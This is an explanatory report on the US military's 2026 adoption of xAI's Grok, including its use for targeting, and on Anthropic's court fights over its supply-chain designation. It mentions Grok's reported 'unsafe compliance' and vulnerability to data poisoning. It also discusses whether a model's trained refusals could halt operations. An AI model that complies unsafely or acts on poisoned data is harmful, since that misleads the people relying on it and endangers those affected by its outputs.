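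A team at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, wrote a report on Grok's safety problems. It found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without added safeguards Grok too readily did what users asked. The warnings reached the agency's head, Ed Forst, according to Futurism. At the Pentagon, a team led by Matthew Johnson, the chief of responsible AI, sent memos about Grok up the chain of command. Johnson left in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, the Journal's sources said. He did not confirm this and referred the newspaper to a farewell post that praised his team.

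People who had reviewed Grok in government also told the Journal that recent tests showed it to be more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated material corrupts the data a model relies on. This may be the most serious complaint for military use, because adversaries have a strong motive to plant such material. Anthropic's two exceptions would not have fixed the problem, because limits on use don't make a model secure, though even a secure model can be misused without them.

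The evidence is limited because the NSA reviewed a version of Grok that was 15 months old by the time of the deal, and the Journal gave no figures for the recent tests. Still, officials in three agencies raised concerns, so it is harder to attribute the criticism to one office's dislike of Musk. The Journal also reported that officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games.

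Parnell replied that the department was "excited to have xAI" and looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil. He called xAI a "national champion" but, in the statement the Journal quoted, did not address the security findings. The GSA said it had evaluated Grok rigorously and followed its established procedures. Musk and xAI did not respond.

Outside groups wanted the government to stop using Grok altogether. In *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*, Branch (2025), who works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that adopting Grok broke the government's own binding rules on AI safety and neutrality. Public Citizen sent the White House budget office a third letter in February, supported by more than 30 organizations, according to its *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

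### Warren's questions

Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote three letters to Hegseth in 2026 asking for much of the information missing from the public record. The letters' account of Grok comes from press reports, so they add no independent evidence about it.

On 15 March she requested the xAI agreement and the department's communications with Musk and the company. She asked what would stop Grok from leaking secrets or absorbing poisoned data, and whether the department had made xAI fix the problems that the NSA and GSA had found. She also asked whether Grok would enter critical operational systems, what would prevent targeting errors if it did, and whether it had gone through the usual testing. Hegseth had until 30 March to reply.

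In her letter of 23 March about Anthropic, she said the designation appeared to be retaliation. She asked what evidence supported the designation and which milder measures Hegseth had considered. She also requested the terms offered to Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked whether other suppliers would get the same terms as OpenAI and whether future contracts would allow surveillance using bulk commercial data.

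Warren wrote that by July the department had given no details of the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She requested the full text of all eight agreements announced in May and asked whether their terms were identical. She also asked how the language xAI accepted in February differed from the language of 1 May. The answer would show whether xAI had agreed to looser terms than its rivals or had only signed first. She set a deadline of 20 July.

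### Musk on autonomous weapons and on Anthropic

Musk had signed three public statements against autonomous weapons before he founded xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) reported that he had signed it. Two years later, according to *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), he and other company founders sent the United Nations a letter that warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Fortune (2017) noted that the press release explicitly called for a ban, while the letter was more cautious.

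Neither letter strictly conflicts with agreeing to "all lawful uses". Both were appeals to governments to act, and a person can want stricter laws while selling under current ones.

The third statement is harder to reconcile with xAI's choice. In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), the signatories observed that strong laws against such weapons did not yet exist, so they promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. The Future of Life Institute (2018) named Musk as a signatory. The pledge set a limit beyond what the law required, which a supplier declines to do when it accepts "all lawful uses". It was also stricter than Anthropic's position, since Amodei could accept fully autonomous weapons once they were reliable, while the signatories held that machines should never decide to kill.

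Whether Musk has broken the pledge depends on what the military does with Grok and on how much help counts as support. The drone contest comes closer to a breach than the contract does, though a human could still choose the swarm's targets.

In February, Musk accused Anthropic and its AI of bias. When the company announced a $30 billion funding round, he replied that its AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men" and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. He later posted that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization" after Michael drew attention to an old version of Claude's guiding principles that encouraged consideration of non-Western perspectives, OPB reported. Musk did not discuss surveillance or weapons in either post, so the posts are little evidence of why xAI accepted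 the terms.

In May, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, leased Anthropic a supercomputer. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) valued the deal at $4 billion. Musk now wrote that, after he had spent time with Anthropic's team, "no one set off my evil detector" (Morningstar, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). The reasons looked commercial. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) pointed to Musk's rivalry with Altman and to SpaceX's coming share sale, which gave Musk a reason to turn unused computing power into revenue. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the lease "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", because a company trying to stay at the frontier would need that computing power itself. Hegseth's post of 27 February, taken literally, would have ruled out the lease, because SpaceX was also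 a military contractor.

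## Grok in military use and Anthropic in court, March to December 2026

### Eight companies on classified networks

Until May, nearly everything the public knew about xAI's classified deal came from officials' remarks. On 1 May the Department of War announced in writing that it had made agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7, "for lawful operational use". The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, along with OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

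Some accounts list seven companies because that morning's press release left out Oracle. Michael's office added Oracle in a post on X a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the department's page now lists all eight.

The announcement doesn't show that Grok was already running on those networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had contracts and others were still finalizing details, and the department disclosed no dates or payment amounts. It is also unclear whether "lawful operational use" means anything different from the "all lawful uses" of February, since a press release may not match a contract's wording.

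Michael presented the list as a remedy for the department's dependence on Anthropic. "It's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", he told CNBC. But not all eight companies can replace Claude. Several mainly supply chips or cloud computing, and six weeks later another official counted only three proprietary models suitable for the most important classified work.

### What Stanley swore about Grok in Iran

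That count comes from an air-pollution lawsuit that the NAACP, the civil rights organization, filed against xAI in April, alleging that the company ran the gas turbines powering its data centers around Southaven, Mississippi, without the required permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that the turbines didn't need permits. On 15 June the federal government asked the court to let it join the case and then to dismiss the suit, partly on national security grounds. It attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer.

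The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes much of the declaration. Stanley called Grok one of four proprietary models that could support national security work and "one of just three" suitable for critical operations on both secret and top-secret networks. The quoted passages don't name the other models. Air Force Times reported that he also said the Pentagon had put Grok into the Maven Smart System for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment".

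News outlets disagree about Stanley's most striking claim because of how the lawyers quoted him. According to the lawyers, Grok, working through Maven, "enabled" US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. But their quotation begins at the word "enabled", so the lawyers supplied the subject themselves. The subject of Stanley's own sentence was "MSS workflows", meaning work done in Maven, according to the news site Spill. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* also credited Maven, while Air Force Times wrote that US forces had used Grok to help deploy the munitions.

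Stanley presented the strikes as proof of the "greatly increased operational efficiency" he attributed to the Grok Gov Model, the version of Grok that the government uses. His claim is roughly that Maven supported the strikes and Grok made Maven more efficient. He did not explain what operators did with Grok or how much slower they would have been without it.

Much of what Maven does doesn't involve a language model. It grew out of a 2017 project that used computer vision to pick out threats in drone video. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), prepared for a House hearing on 14 May, credited Maven and a second data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Iran. The statement didn't mention Grok, but this is weak evidence against Grok's importance because it didn't name any other company's model either. According to the declaration, Maven's users process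 nearly two billion tokens (the small units of text that a language model reads and writes) on the top-secret network each day, but that figure covers Maven as a whole and doesn't show Grok's share.

Air Force Times placed the 96 hours in the first four days of combat, but Spill noted that the testimony gives no specific dates. The campaign began in February, so its first four days were over by early March. Yet on 7 March Metz still listed xAI among the companies whose models the military was not using on classified systems. Either that list was out of date, the 96 hours fell later in the war, or Maven supported those strikes before Grok was part of it. Stanley's reference to Grok makes the last possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

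According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had also used Anthropic's Claude models in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". Trump had ordered a halt to their use by then, but the department was still within its six-month phase-out. When Bloomberg later asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

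The military therefore seems to have used both models for targeting, even though their makers had taken opposite positions on the contract. "Targeting" can mean summarizing intelligence about a site, ranking a list of sites or matching weapons to them, and a person can approve every strike that results. Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons would not forbid any of this. The quoted parts of the declaration do not describe any use of Grok that Anthropic's terms would clearly have ruled out.

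A sworn statement by a named official is better evidence than anything reporters had in February. But Stanley wrote his to support a motion whose success depended partly on the court's respect for executive judgment, so he had good reason to make Grok sound indispensable. He claimed that the government model had features "found in no other frontier AI model" and that many military tools would suffer if the department could not keep upgrading it. This fits poorly with Michael's assurance, six weeks earlier, that the department had stopped relying on any one supplier. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which is helping to represent the NAACP, dismissed the national security argument as "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy corporations".

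xAI then made the claim itself. In a brief to a federal appeals court on 12 October, it wrote that US forces rely on Grok "for targeting operations" in a conflict that was still going on, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The company did not name the conflict, and it cited declarations already filed in the case, so the brief adds little independent evidence. It matters more as a public statement by a company that had not answered reporters' questions about its military work. xAI evidently saw targeting as something to advertise to a court. It also told the judges that the same facilities supported Claude and Gemini, so a shutdown would have affected Anthropic too.

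The lawsuit continued despite the national security argument. In October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could dismiss the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she denied xAI's motion to dismiss, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reported. Neither decision settled whether the turbines broke the law.

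### Grok reaches the department's everyday AI platform

Grok was in the military's targeting software before most of the military's office workers could use it. On 31 August, the Pentagon added Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the platform that had offered Google's Gemini since December 2025. By then, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

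The new version, Grok for Government, came from Starshield AI, a SpaceX business. It has clearance for sensitive but unclassified material. The department's examples of its use were routine tasks: market research for equipment buyers and supply-chain management for logistics staff. Users can choose how long the model reasons before it answers.

The department's general workforce could first log in and use Grok on GenAI.mil on 31 August, though earlier announcements might have suggested that this had happened months before. In December 2025 the department announced that it would build Grok into the platform and aimed for a first deployment in early 2026, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk's xAI To Power Military AI Platform*. Hegseth promised in January that Grok would arrive within the month. Both announcements described plans, since Parnell was still looking forward to putting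 Grok on the platform in late February. Axios' February report that xAI had lifted its ordinary safeguards for unclassified work can still be right, because the department had held a contract for Grok prototypes since July 2025 and could use the model elsewhere.

The department had also planned to include Claude. Vincent (2026) wrote in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the dispute over contract terms derailed that plan.

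Removing Claude from the systems that already used it was harder. The department's 180-day deadline expired around the start of September, while Quiroz-Gutierrez gave the end of September as the last date for the wider federal phase-out. It is unclear whether the department had moved all its classified work to other models by then, and some evidence suggests it had not. Breaking Defense noted in May that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the ban. In August the government and Anthropic were still discussing how they might work together on Mythos.

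### The contract papers

In September The Intercept reported on contract documents it had obtained through its lawsuit. They include the July 2025 agreements and later amendments, but the only contract for classified networks is OpenAI's. The government had not yet produced the equivalent documents for xAI, Google or Anthropic, so the terms xAI accepted in February were still not public.

OpenAI's amendment, dated 27 February, has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. None of the released papers about xAI or Google has an oversight section. The OpenAI amendment also allows the company's engineers to work at the military commands that run wars.

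The papers are poor evidence that OpenAI negotiated some oversight and xAI did not, though that may be true. OpenAI's section appears in an amendment for classified work, and the matching xAI document is missing. Outsiders cannot read OpenAI's section, so it might let the company monitor the military's use of its model, let the military monitor the company's engineers, or cover something else. A contract can provide for oversight under a different heading. The government also redacted the descriptions of several items it had added to later versions of the agreements.

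Two of the released documents indicated that the department had asked OpenAI to minimize how often its models refused military requests. The department and OpenAI both replied that these were drafts, released in error, and that the final contract had no such provision. If that's right, the request was at least put in writing during the negotiations. It would fit Tillipman's point that Hegseth's January demand could cover a model's trained refusals. It is unknown whether the department asked xAI for the same thing, and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions.

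### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. It challenged his use of a defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in the federal district court in San Francisco. The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, and their first rounds had opposite results.

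On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic summary judgment on every claim except that Trump had exceeded his own authority. Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, made when the important facts are not in dispute. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public views on AI safety, and had relied on an "empty invocation of national security". She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defense a few days before he declared Anthropic a danger, that his department kept negotiating afterwards, and that officials were still discussing Mythos with the company, all of which would be unlikely if they truly feared sabotage. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals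 court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of a court managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They heard arguments in May and upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

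Much of the decision depended on the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote this definition with hostile states and other bad actors in mind, and that an American company openly insisting on its contract terms is neither.

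Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the definition does not require a bad motive or secrecy. He read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", a phrase that CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes from the opinion. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.) A supplier that can restrict how its model works in the field might count as a risk even if its reasons are honorable.

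Katsas also thought courts owe the department "more deference" on national security assessments. He took seriously Hegseth's warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority found the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the definition. Using the same methods of interpretation and the act's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She said the majority's reading would make a contractor a certain manipulator, not merely a risk, once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable.

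The text partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and lawyers usually read a vague final item as the same kind of thing as the items before it. Katsas' definition of "manipulate" is broad enough to cover almost any software supplier that controls its own product, so Henderson seems to have the stronger argument on this point. The majority is more convincing about the danger. Anthropic had no switch to block the military's requests, but a model trained to refuse certain tasks can refuse one at a bad moment without anyone at the company acting.

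The majority's reading could also apply to other suppliers. OpenAI kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had, so it may be better able to enforce its restrictions. The department accepted OpenAI's terms and has not called them unreasonable, but OpenAI's protection depends partly on the department not changing its position. A supplier that accepted "all lawful uses" with no exceptions, as officials say xAI did, would have no usage restrictions to enforce and would face much less risk under this law.

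The terms other suppliers accepted do not seem to have mattered much in either case. Reuters' account of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning does not mention xAI or its terms. The closest reference in the California case is Hegseth's undisputed remark to Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. This makes legal sense, because xAI's consent shows that the department could buy elsewhere but does not show that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything.

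The two rulings can both remain in force because they concern different statutes and the D.C. Circuit does not review decisions of the California court. After 25 September the department could still keep Claude out of its own supply chains under the 2018 act, but Lin's ruling barred it from using the other designation and barred the government from enforcing the wider bans. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

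On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit rather than a panel of three. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's last update, on 16 November, listed the case as ongoing and recorded no decision on the request.
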